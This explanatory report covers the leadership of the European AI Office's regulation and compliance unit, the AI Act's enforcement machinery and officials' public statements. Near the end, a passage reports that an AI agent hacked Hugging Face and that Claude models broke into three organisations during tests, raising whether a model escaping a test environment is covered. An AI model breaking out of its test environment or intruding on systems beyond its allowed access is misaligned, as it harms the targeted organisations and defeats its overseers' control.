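# The leadership of Unit A2, the European AI Office's Regulation and Compliance Unit

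## What Unit A2 does and who it answers to

Unit A2, "Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Compliance", is the part of the European Commission's AI Office that prepares guidance and legal acts under the EU's AI Act and helps to enforce it. Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, oversees the unit. Kilian Gross led it from 2020, at first under its older name, "AI Policy Development and Coordination". The Commission has since made him director for enabling and emerging technologies, as the regulatory news service MLex reported on 26 November 2025 in *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission*. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a conference biography, already lists him in that post.

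The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties of disclosure, and most other systems carry none. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other products run. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.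 The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Who enforces a rule depends on whether it applies to a model or to a system that runs on the model, such as a chatbot.

### The chain of command

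The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024 (European Commission, 2024), and it is formally Directorate A of DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. It has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The present arrangement dates from June 2024, when Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that Sioli would run the Office and Gross its regulatory unit.

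The head of Unit A2 is a middle manager who reports to Sioli, who in turn reports to Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CNECT. Viola still held that post on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted him at a telecoms event. He works under Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, who speaks for the AI Office politically. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that she replied in 2026 to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to police advanced models. Only the College of Commissioners, made up of the President and the other members, is above Virkkunen. Under the European Commission's Rules of Procedure, the College's members take part in decisions on an equal footing and bear collective responsibility for them.

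Three people rank between the head of Unit A2 and the body with final responsibility for a fine. Gross ranked slightly higher than the title suggests because he was also deputy director of the AI Office.

### The unit's tasks

The most detailed account of the unit's work comes from its job advertisements, which are all titled *Make a difference*. According to the one from May 2025, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), the unit coordinates implementing legislation and guidance, and acts as secretariat to the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It facilitates the code of practice for general-purpose models, follows the work on technical standards, and runs a service desk for companies with questions. It also coordinates the AI Office's staff and budget with the director, which may partly explain why the unit's head also served as deputy.

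These instruments differ a good deal in legal force:

- **Guidelines** explain how the Commission reads the law. The guidelines on prohibited practices are an example.
- **Implementing acts** are binding and fill in practical detail, after a committee of member-state representatives has given its opinion.
- **Delegated acts** are also binding. They supplement the law or amend its less essential parts, and under the AI Act they fail if the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.
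- **Codes of practice** are voluntary. A company may sign one to help show that it complies, or find another way of showing it.
- **Harmonised standards** come from the European standardisation bodies. A company that follows them enjoys a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirement.

The unit's own description had changed by December 2025, eight months before the AI Office could enforce anything against a model provider. In the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), from that month, the unit also manages the rules on prohibited practices and the review of the Act's list of high-risk uses, "contributes to investigations and possible infringements", and "administers sanctions". The Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), from July, is for a legal officer to work on compliance assessments and investigations, and requires previous experience of such work at an authority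 or for regulated companies. Some of the difference between the notices comes from the posts advertised, since the May notice was for a team leader in product-safety law. But the description of the whole unit also changed, which suggests that a unit focused on drafting was preparing for casework.

Unit A3, the AI Safety unit, is Unit A2's technical counterpart. According to an August 2025 notice (European Commission, 2025), it is responsible for testing protocols, assessing models' capabilities and risks, working directly with leading AI companies, and monitoring the code of practice. Roughly, Unit A3 finds out what a model does and Unit A2 works out what the law requires, though both take part in investigations. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), a joint call for the two units, describes case teams of technologists who evaluate models, lawyers who look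 for infringements, paralegals who keep the case file, and operations staff who track deadlines.

### Who decides in an enforcement case

Officials investigate and draft, and the European Commission decides. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the powers over general-purpose models, and Article 101 covers the fines. The procedure is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed on 20 July 2026.

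A case against a model provider will normally begin with talks. The law firm WSGR noted in a client alert of 3 August 2026 that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. Officials can hold these talks without a decision from anyone higher up.

If talks do not settle the matter, the next step is usually a request for information, a formal letter asking the provider for documents or answers. The European Commission says its AI Safety unit "prepares Commission decisions" of this kind. A provider that ignores the letter or gives false answers risks a fine for that alone.

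The Commission can also demand access to the model itself to evaluate it, through a decision that specifies the technical means, conditions and time limit. This access can include source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the hosting infrastructure, and anything the provider's employees can access. The Commission may tell the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It may also appoint outside experts to run them, after checking their ties to AI companies over at least the previous twelve months.

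All of this can happen before the Commission opens proceedings, and so can interim measures, the regulation's most drastic powers. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may issue a decision keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the law.

Once proceedings are open, a fine requires several further steps:

1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
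2. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
3. On request, the provider sees the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. As a rule, its outside lawyers and experts may see the full file, on terms that the Commission lays down in another decision.
4. The Commission adopts a decision imposing a fine, or closes the case, also by decision.

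The Commission can also close a case more leniently by taking commitments the provider offers to reduce a risk and making them binding by decision. If the provider then breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for providers with turnover above 500 million euros, including the largest developers. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step, even a request for documents, restarts this period, but in principle the total cannot exceed ten years.

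It is less clear who signs these decisions. The European Commission's regulation gives them all to "the Commission" without specifying which ones the full College must take. The College can empower a single Commissioner to take management or administrative measures on its behalf, so routine requests may well never reach the full College, though a large fine probably would. The regulation gives the head of Unit A2 no decision to take alone. The head has influence through drafting and advising on whether a case is worth bringing.

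### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the high-risk rules, but it also widened the AI Office's supervision from models to many of the systems that run on them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

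- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or that are such a platform or search engine themselves.

The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a travel agency's chatbot on the same model. National authorities also supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems used by police, border authorities and banks, even when the same company built the model and the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

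The AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, over the systems in its charge. It can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, although any answer it gives must be correct. It can also issue a decision that obliges the company to answer, which the company can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. Officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists and a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. Fines follow the AI Act's general scale, which for a banned practice reaches 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. To force compliance, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaches the rules, it can ask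 the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

The Omnibus gives these powers to "the AI Office", while the rules on models name "the Commission". Article 3 of the AI Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the different wording does not make Sioli or the head of Unit A2 an independent regulator.

The procedural rules for these newer cases are not finished. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was still commenting on a draft on 19 November 2026, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The rules for cases against model providers took effect on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

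### The enforcement calendar

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models that reach the market from this date on |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
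| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The date matters for anything Gross or Sioli said about enforcement. From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of new models had legal duties that the AI Office had no power to enforce, as WSGR pointed out. The Office could rely only on cooperation during that year, and officials' talk of cooperation partly reflected that.

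In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the final text is dated 8 July, less than four weeks before the original deadline of 2 August. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Unit A2 follows the standards work and deals with those authorities, but it does not control either.

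## Kilian Gross, head of Unit A2 from 2020

Kilian Gross is a German lawyer who had worked at the European Commission for about twenty years before he took over Unit A2 on 16 January 2020. According to the DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, he began as an in-house lawyer, working mainly on competition law, and then joined the Commission's Legal Service, which advises the other departments and represents the Commission in court. There he worked on tax and later on state aid, the EU's rules on government subsidies to companies.

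In February 2010 he moved to DG Energy, the Commission's energy department, as deputy head of a policy coordination unit, and was its acting head for a time. During those years the unit prepared the Energy Roadmap 2050 and the EU's 2030 energy framework, and Gross set up and managed a legal team in the unit.

In November 2015 Gross joined the cabinet, or private office, of Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner then in charge of digital policy. He handled research, the data economy, e-commerce, innovation and infringement cases. After Oettinger took over the budget and personnel portfolio in January 2017, Gross dealt mainly with the anti-fraud office and the human resources department. He therefore had little more than a year of experience in digital policy when he arrived at Unit A2. Judging by his earlier posts, he seems to have come as an experienced lawyer and manager and learned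 about AI on the job.

### Drafting the AI Act

The Commission published its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence on 19 February 2020, five weeks after Gross arrived, so most of the text probably existed before he took over. A white paper sets out policy options before the Commission proposes a law. This one covered how to get more companies and public bodies to use AI and what to do about the risks of particular uses. Unit A2 wrote it, according to the *CV of Kilian Gross* from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. The paper drew on the work of the High-Level Expert Group, a panel of outside experts appointed by the Commission in 2018.

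A public consultation on the paper ran until June 2020, and the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The unit prepared both the proposal and an updated Coordinated Plan, which was meant to align the member states' AI policies and support measures. For the next three years the unit followed the negotiations on the Act while putting the plan into practice. The same officials were responsible for both regulating and promoting AI, which helps explain how Gross later talked about the law.

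Commission proposals don't name their authors, so it is harder to say who wrote this one. EBRAINS credits the proposal to Gross "with his team". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* calls Gabriele Mazzini the draft's principal author. Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer in the unit, was on the legal team that drafted the proposal, according to her biography at CPDP, a data protection conference. She then followed the negotiations with the European Parliament and the Council and helped set up the AI Office. Most likely, Mazzini led the writing, Ivanova and other lawyers worked on it with him, and Gross managed the team and answered for the text to his superiors.

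Mazzini was still presenting the Act on the Commission's behalf on 29 April 2024, at a Diplo Foundation event summarised in Digital Watch's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). By September 2025 he had become a critic, telling the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. This criticism probably applies better to the end of the negotiations than to the first draft, since the unit had fourteen months between the White Paper and the proposal.

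The negotiations changed the text a great deal. Laura Caroli, a former senior policy adviser at the European Parliament, described the Act as essentially a product-safety law that became a "hybrid" as it came to resemble the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban, 2024, *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024*). She said that the negotiators included more experts in product safety than in fundamental rights. She recalled that the other negotiating parties at first rejected the fundamental rights impact assessment. The final text requires public authorities, and banks and insurers for certain uses, to carry out this assessment before they use a high-risk system. The requirement will apply from December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Caroli was on the Parliament's side in this argument, so her account is first-hand but partisan.

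The largest addition was a set of rules for general-purpose models. The April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. Parliament and the Council worked these out during the negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The draft that Gross's unit wrote therefore lacks most of the rules that the AI Office now enforces directly against companies such as OpenAI. The unit did prepare the proposal, as his biographies state, but it did not write all of the final law.

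For part of this period, Gross also led the legal team that prepared the European Chips Act, the EU's law to support semiconductor production, and that supported the negotiations on it. The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, and it came into force in September 2023, during the AI Act negotiations. His years on state aid were presumably useful, because the law is partly about how governments may subsidise chip factories.

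### Head of the renamed unit and deputy director

Gross became head of the renamed unit on 16 June 2024, according to his IAPP speaker biography. IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, and he was due to speak at its congresses in 2024 and 2025.

Gross probably gained his second title, deputy director of the AI Office, between January and September 2025. The European Commission listed him only as head of unit for a webinar in November 2024, as did C5 Communications' *European Forum on AI Law, Safety & Governance*, the programme of a Brussels conference in January 2025. *Workshop European Commission* (2025), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, gives both titles for a workshop he led in Berlin on 17 September 2025. Conference organisers sometimes shorten speakers' titles, so he may have become deputy director earlier.

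### What Gross and his unit told companies

Gross set out his view of the Act most directly in *A Europe's vision for AI*, a set of slides from about December 2024. He said the Act provides legal certainty and is "innovation friendly". He opened with a passage from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's July 2024 political guidelines, in which she argued that Europe already leads on safe AI and should now aim to lead on innovation. Another slide repeated the instruction to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to ensure "timely and predictable" implementation of the EU's digital laws. The slides do not mention investigations or fines.

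Most of it is about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The Act required every member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2026. Gross laid out a schedule for helping them:

- a first meeting of national officials on 5 December 2024, to discuss a paper from the AI Office;
- a two-year support project from January 2025, with common guidelines, training and pilots;
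- consultations in the first half of 2025;
- an implementing act with common rules within the third quarter of 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law to widen the use of sandboxes and to have the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox from 2028. The Council of the EU has published the proposal.

On 28 November 2024 Gross and Irina Orssich, who headed the unit's work on governance, spoke at the first webinar of the AI Pact. Companies that join the Pact promise to apply parts of the Act before they have to. The first hundred or so had signed pledges on 25 September, according to the European Commission. The webinar explained the Act's aims, its risk levels and the role of the AI Office, and the Commission invited participants to report what they found difficult.

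Ivanova explained this thinking more fully at the Brussels symposium on 8 October 2024. Marcu and colleagues report that she thought the Act's success depended on its implementation framework and on active engagement with AI providers. She pointed to commitments under the Pact from Google, IBM, OpenAI and small firms. She also said that the AI Office was hiring experts and building the technical infrastructure it would need for enforcement, so the unit did not see cooperation as a substitute for enforcement. Bird & Bird's *All you need is AI* describes another event, where Ivanova told companies that there would be no fines at first. This changed little for providers of general-purpose models, because the Act itself ruled out fines until August 2026.

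Members of the European Parliament were less satisfied with the preparations. On 27 January 2025 the two groups monitoring the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act reported to the internal market committee. As the title of Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* indicates, they found both lacking in the Commission's implementation. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, presented the findings on that law. Three days later Gross was due to join a panel on codes of practice and guidelines at a conference in Brussels, with speakers from the AI developer Aleph Alpha and the electronics company Logitech. Benifei was also listed as a speaker at the conference.

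In 2024, after Parliament had approved the AI Act, Gross, Olga Nowicka of OpenAI and Dominik Rehse of ZEW discussed how to test large generative models that might pose systemic risks. The Act had left this open, as ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure* explains. According to ZEW's *Implementing the AI Act*, the institute planned to begin with a proposal from its own research and then have the panel debate it, along with the institutions that good oversight would need. The Commission settled the legal side, its procedure for getting access to models, only in July 2026, after Gross had been appointed to another post.

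In November 2024 the European Commission (2024) asked companies and others for practical examples to help it explain what counts as an AI system and which practices the Act prohibits. It gave them four weeks and promised the guidelines for early 2025. It published the unit's first guidelines, on prohibited practices, on 4 February 2025, two days after the deadline, when the prohibitions began to apply.

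The code of practice for general-purpose models followed a similar course. Ivanova had told the Brussels symposium that more than 1,000 stakeholders were taking part in the drafting. IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that on 5 June 2025 the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for large technology companies, complained that the code and other guidelines were still missing and asked for more time. The Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect, and did not postpone them. The association was right that companies would have very little time to prepare, though it had an interest in delay.

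The guidance on high-risk systems came much later. In September 2025 the AI Office told member states that it would split the guidelines into two sets, according to a document reported by Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*. One set would explain which systems count as high-risk, and the other what each company in the supply chain has to do. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline. It published a draft on classification on 19 May, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Under the Act's original timetable, companies would have had less than eleven weeks between that draft and the start of the rules.

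**Standards and delay.** Technical standards were the weakest part of the promise of legal certainty, and the unit was warned early. On a panel with Ivanova in October 2024, Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, said that the standards due by April 2025 were still a long way off because agreeing on the wording was so laborious. Her more basic objection was that the presumption of compliance that comes with a standard leaves the authorities to prove a breach, and that the companies that can afford to send the most people to the drafting have the most influence over the text.

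In April 2025 the standardisation organisations told Euronews (2025) that work on the standards would take up much of that year and, for some standards, continue into 2026. They said they were taking "extraordinary measures" to speed it up, in close discussion with the AI Office. They later missed an autumn deadline as well.

Gross advertised legal certainty about two months after a consumer representative had publicly told one of his lawyers that the standards were badly late. He may have meant only that one European law is easier to follow than twenty-seven national ones, and he had no power to make the standardisation bodies work faster. But a company that relied on the slide and planned for August 2026 would have been preparing for a date that the AI Omnibus later postponed by sixteen months or more.

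IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that Commission representatives promised in the summer of 2025 to keep to the timetable, and describes the later change as a reversal in tone. The promise came from the Commission as a whole, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Gross. He could not have granted a delay himself, since any change to the Act would need to go back through the legislative process, as Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, had pointed out in June. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. A representative later justified it by saying that the standards "are not ready", much as Giovannini had warned a year earlier.

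### The move to Directorate C

A week after that proposal, on 26 November 2025, the Commission announced Gross's appointment as director for enabling and emerging technologies. MLex reported that he was still deputy director of the AI Office that day and that the Commission had not yet confirmed his start date. His speaker page for the EBRAINS Summit 2025 already gives the new title, so he probably changed jobs around the end of the year. His colleagues had been sharing his speaking engagements before then. IAPP's biography lists Gross for a 20 November session on the AI Act and data protection, but the agenda, IAPP's *Bridging GDPR and the AI Act* (2025), names Joanna Jużak, a legal and policy officer at the AI Office.

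The new post is a promotion from leading a unit to leading Directorate C of DG CNECT. Gross now oversees the EuroHPC initiative, which builds supercomputers in Europe. In his slides of late 2024, he had already listed it among the sources of computing power for AI developers. He is also responsible for carrying out the EU's Quantum Strategy and preparing a future Quantum Act, and his staff manage the EU's work on other emerging technologies. His directorate implements the Chips Act, whose first proposal he helped to write, and is preparing its revision.

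## Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office

Lucilla Sioli is an Italian economist who has worked at the European Commission since 1997 and took charge of the AI Office in June 2024. She studied political science at the Catholic University of Milan, according to Berlucchi's *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article on the university's website. *Lucilla Sioli*, a short biography from the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), lists two doctorates in economics, one from the same university and one from Southampton. IHI is a partnership between the EU and the health industry, and Sioli sits on its governing board.

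Until 2024 she was director for AI and digital industry in DG CNECT. A conference biography, *Lucilla Sioli*, lists the AI Act and the Chips Act among her responsibilities, and her directorate also supported research in microelectronics, photonics and robotics. Gross has since taken over her responsibility for computer chips.

Berlucchi writes that Sioli led the work on the AI Act under the political guidance of Thierry Breton, the commissioner at the time. The article is a tribute to a former student and may overstate her role a little, but the claim fits her rank, since she ran the directorate while Gross managed the lawyers who drafted the proposal.

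### From directorate to AI Office

The Commission announced on 29 May 2024 that Sioli would head the new Office. Kroet described the change as "a restructuring of an existing unit" in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. More precisely, Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission turned Department A of DG CNECT into the AI Office and gave Gross what the outlet called the most important unit. The change took effect on 16 June. Sioli had said that formal approval would take longer.

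The choice of an insider therefore followed largely from the earlier decision to build the Office out of a directorate that already had a director. Kroet mentions no rival candidates or objections to Sioli.

While Sioli was still in her old job, Daniele Bellasio, deputy editor of the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, nearly made the case for appointing an insider. At the Milan event that Berlucchi describes, he credited Europe's early lead in AI law to years of work by Sioli's department, which had studied how to regulate AI while the large companies were developing it. An outsider would have had about eight months to learn all this before the first prohibitions took effect.

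One argument against her appointment is that she had been in charge of preparing the law she now had to make work, and might be slow to admit its faults. Another is that her biographies describe work on policy and research funding but don't mention investigating companies. That mattered little in 2024, when the Office mostly had guidance to write, but it matters more now that the Office can open cases.

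### Promoting AI and policing it

Enforcement is only part of Sioli's job. In a conversation on 28 August 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), she said that three or four of the Office's six units develop policy and fund research and innovation. According to IHI, her job also includes international cooperation and work on AI in health care, robotics and advanced manufacturing. The speaker's note in European Week of Regions and Cities' *Lucilla Sioli* describes her task as making Europe "an AI Continent" and does not mention the AI Act.

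The phrase comes from the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025. Much of the plan is about computing power. "AI factories" are public supercomputing centres that the EU is upgrading with AI chips. They also offer training and engineering help, free of charge to universities, start-ups and small firms. "Gigafactories" would be much larger sites for training the most advanced models. Private companies would run most of the capacity, and governments would pay for a part. Sioli told CSIS that she wanted at least four or five gigafactories and that more than 76 expressions of interest had arrived. A companion plan, the Apply AI Strategy, is meant to remove obstacles to using AI in sectors such as health care and manufacturing.

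The Office still handles both enforcement and innovation. At a meeting on 16 November 2026, it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on both, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Sioli is the main advocate of keeping innovation policy and trust policy together, and calls them "two sides of the same coin". She argues on economic grounds that businesses and citizens will not use a technology they distrust, and that rules create trust, so the rules are part of the policy for spreading AI. She blames Europe's lag on a single market that is still fragmented, especially in employment and capital, a lack of large platforms with their own data and cloud computing, and weaker local networks of technology firms than those around Silicon Valley or Seattle. She does not think regulation explains the lag.

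The argument is plausible, but the evidence she gave for it at CSIS was weak. She cited the response to the gigafactories as a sign that companies understood the Act and were willing to invest anyway. But the gigafactories come with public money, and a company may want subsidised computing power whatever it thinks of the Act.

In Milan, before her appointment, Sioli said that writing the Act was "very complicated" because of tensions between defending people's rights and always having innovative technology available. By August 2025 she was saying that there is "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". The two statements can be reconciled, since a well-written law might resolve a tension that its drafters felt. Still, in the later statement she sounds less like someone describing the work and more like someone defending the result.

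The two jobs could conflict because an office that needs companies to invest in Europe has a reason to go easy on them when they break the rules. The conflict would probably be sharpest over a European developer such as Mistral, which the Office supervises and whose success would also count as a success for its industrial policy. Bellasio raised a related worry in Milan, that strong protection of rights could push investment towards less regulated markets such as China and the United States. But that is an objection to strict rules, and it would apply equally if a separate agency enforced them.

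An episode from 2025 gives some support to the worry about incentives. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May, and on 12 May Sioli said it would come in July. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, attributed the delay to efforts to align the code with the Commission's guidelines and to win the support of major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. But a voluntary code needs signatories, so an office with no promotional role might also have waited.

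Critics of the Office have focused on its resources and resolve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen asking them to use these powers "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. A director who also oversees supercomputers and research grants has less time for those companies, though none of these criticisms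 is a demand to split the Office.

Sioli does not take the formal decisions herself, which offers some protection. Her influence comes earlier, when officials decide which companies to question and how hard.

### The CSIS conversation of August 2025

Sioli gave the fullest public account of her views on the model rules at the event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She joined from Brussels and was interviewed by Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act for the European Parliament. Caroli raised most of the awkward subjects but seldom pressed Sioli beyond her first answer.

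**Enforcing the model rules.** The duties for new general-purpose models had applied for less than four weeks when Sioli spoke. She went over the dates for new and older models but didn't mention investigations or fines. Her list of what would follow in 2026 included the high-risk rules and the transparency rules, but not the date on which the Office would get its enforcement powers. She may have been keeping to the question, which was about possible delays. But a listener who knew nothing else about the Act would have thought the Office could only ask questions.

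Sioli stressed that 17 independent experts appointed by the Commission, rather than the Commission itself, had written the code of practice. The Commission and the member states had then endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. More than 25 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. She compared the code to a checklist that makes it easier for officials in Brussels to see whether a company is meeting its obligations.

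Caroli asked whether companies that signed the code would get more trust from the Commission and perhaps more freedom in how they applied the measures. Sioli agreed about the trust and said it "goes in both directions", since the companies had helped to shape the code and knew it well. She did not address the suggestion of more freedom.

Sioli confirmed that the Act also binds companies that did not sign. "We will be asking them how they are complying," she said. She expected to ask them more questions, because officials would have more information to work through, and insisted that this was not unfriendly. She did not name any company that had refused. Meta has not signed, and X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares.

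Refusing the code therefore brings more paperwork and closer attention. The first formal requests for information, in September 2026, partly fit what Sioli had described. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is impossible to tell whether signing the code spared any provider a request.

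**Simplification.** Companies were asking the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules because they doubted that the technical standards would be ready. Sioli neither promised nor ruled out a delay. She said that the standardisation bodies had until the end of August to report their progress, and that the Commission would then judge whether companies could realistically use the standards by the following summer. Like Zenner in June, she pointed out that the Commission could not change the date alone.

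Sioli's answer was careful, and more open than the one Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, gave soon afterwards. On 22 September he told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" on the Act was "not on the table", Euronews reported. That did not rule out delaying one part of the law, which the Commission proposed two months later. Sioli's answer was more useful for predicting the outcome because she had said what the decision would depend on.

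**Relations with the United States.** Caroli said that the US administration saw Europe as a continent of fear and overregulation. Sioli replied that the Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, exempts research and development, and gives companies one set of rules instead of a possible 27. She estimated that 90 percent of the AI market is unregulated, but gave no source. Her figure describes the market for applications, whereas the developers of the largest models all have duties under the Act.

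She spoke warmly of international cooperation but gave few examples. She said the closest recent work was in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members had met in Canada and were testing models together. The network's name was unsettled because the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from theirs. She described the EU and the United States as allies who should not compete with each other, and doubted that AI development should always be seen as a race. She was more reserved about China's new plan for global AI governance. She welcomed the offer of dialogue but said that responsible AI also includes data protection and respect for copyright, subjects that might be "uncomfortable" for some parts of the world.

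### Statements in 2026

On 20 January, Sioli made the same argument about trust to more than 200 guests at the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce. She acknowledged that companies and people outside Europe had criticised the Act. "We want users to use AI," she said, adding that many organisations would struggle to trust it without a legal framework, according to ITnation's *The EU AI Act, unpacked* (2026).

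In August she had described a postponement as something companies wanted and the Commission was still assessing. On 4 February she presented the AI Omnibus, which proposed one, to the European Parliament's AI working group and discussed it with the members. Her shift seems to be the outcome of the test she had set, since the standards were late, rather than a change of mind.

Sioli also changed how she talked about American technology. In June 2026 the US government temporarily made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned an Anthropic employee about this on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Sioli, still director of the AI Office, spoke there about the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI. She said that the plan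 offered a blueprint for organising access to the models, including the choice of "trusted users", and that it should strengthen Europe's defences without making it dependent on frontier models. She saw the issue as not only one of competition but "also very much a question of technological sovereignty and security."

Eleven months earlier she had told an American audience that allies should invest together. But she had already warned in Milan in 2024 that Europeans who could not build their own generative models would depend on other people's, with risks for their data and their culture. Washington's decision gave her a concrete example, and the risk was now that Europeans would lose access altogether.

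In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Enforcement of the model rules was due to start days later, on 2 August.

The Commission's public response came from Virkkunen and unnamed officials, and none of it was attributed to Sioli. Virkkunen's official statement on the start of enforcement referred to AI "that people and businesses can understand and trust" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. One said that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI,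 Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Another said that the incidents showed why developers must monitor their models. Sioli may have been one of these officials.

Either way, the approach was the one she had described at CSIS, which was to talk first and take formal steps only if needed. According to the European Commission, the AI Office had held compliance dialogues with providers over the previous year, and the early warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that these were of some use. But the talks had not prevented the break-ins, and the warnings came afterwards.

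By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Sioli had cited the exemption for research and development to reassure her American audience, and a company could now try to use it as a defence. It would not be a complete defence, because at least some duties begin before a model is on sale. The European Commission says that providers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

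## Who has run the unit and AI Act enforcement since Gross moved

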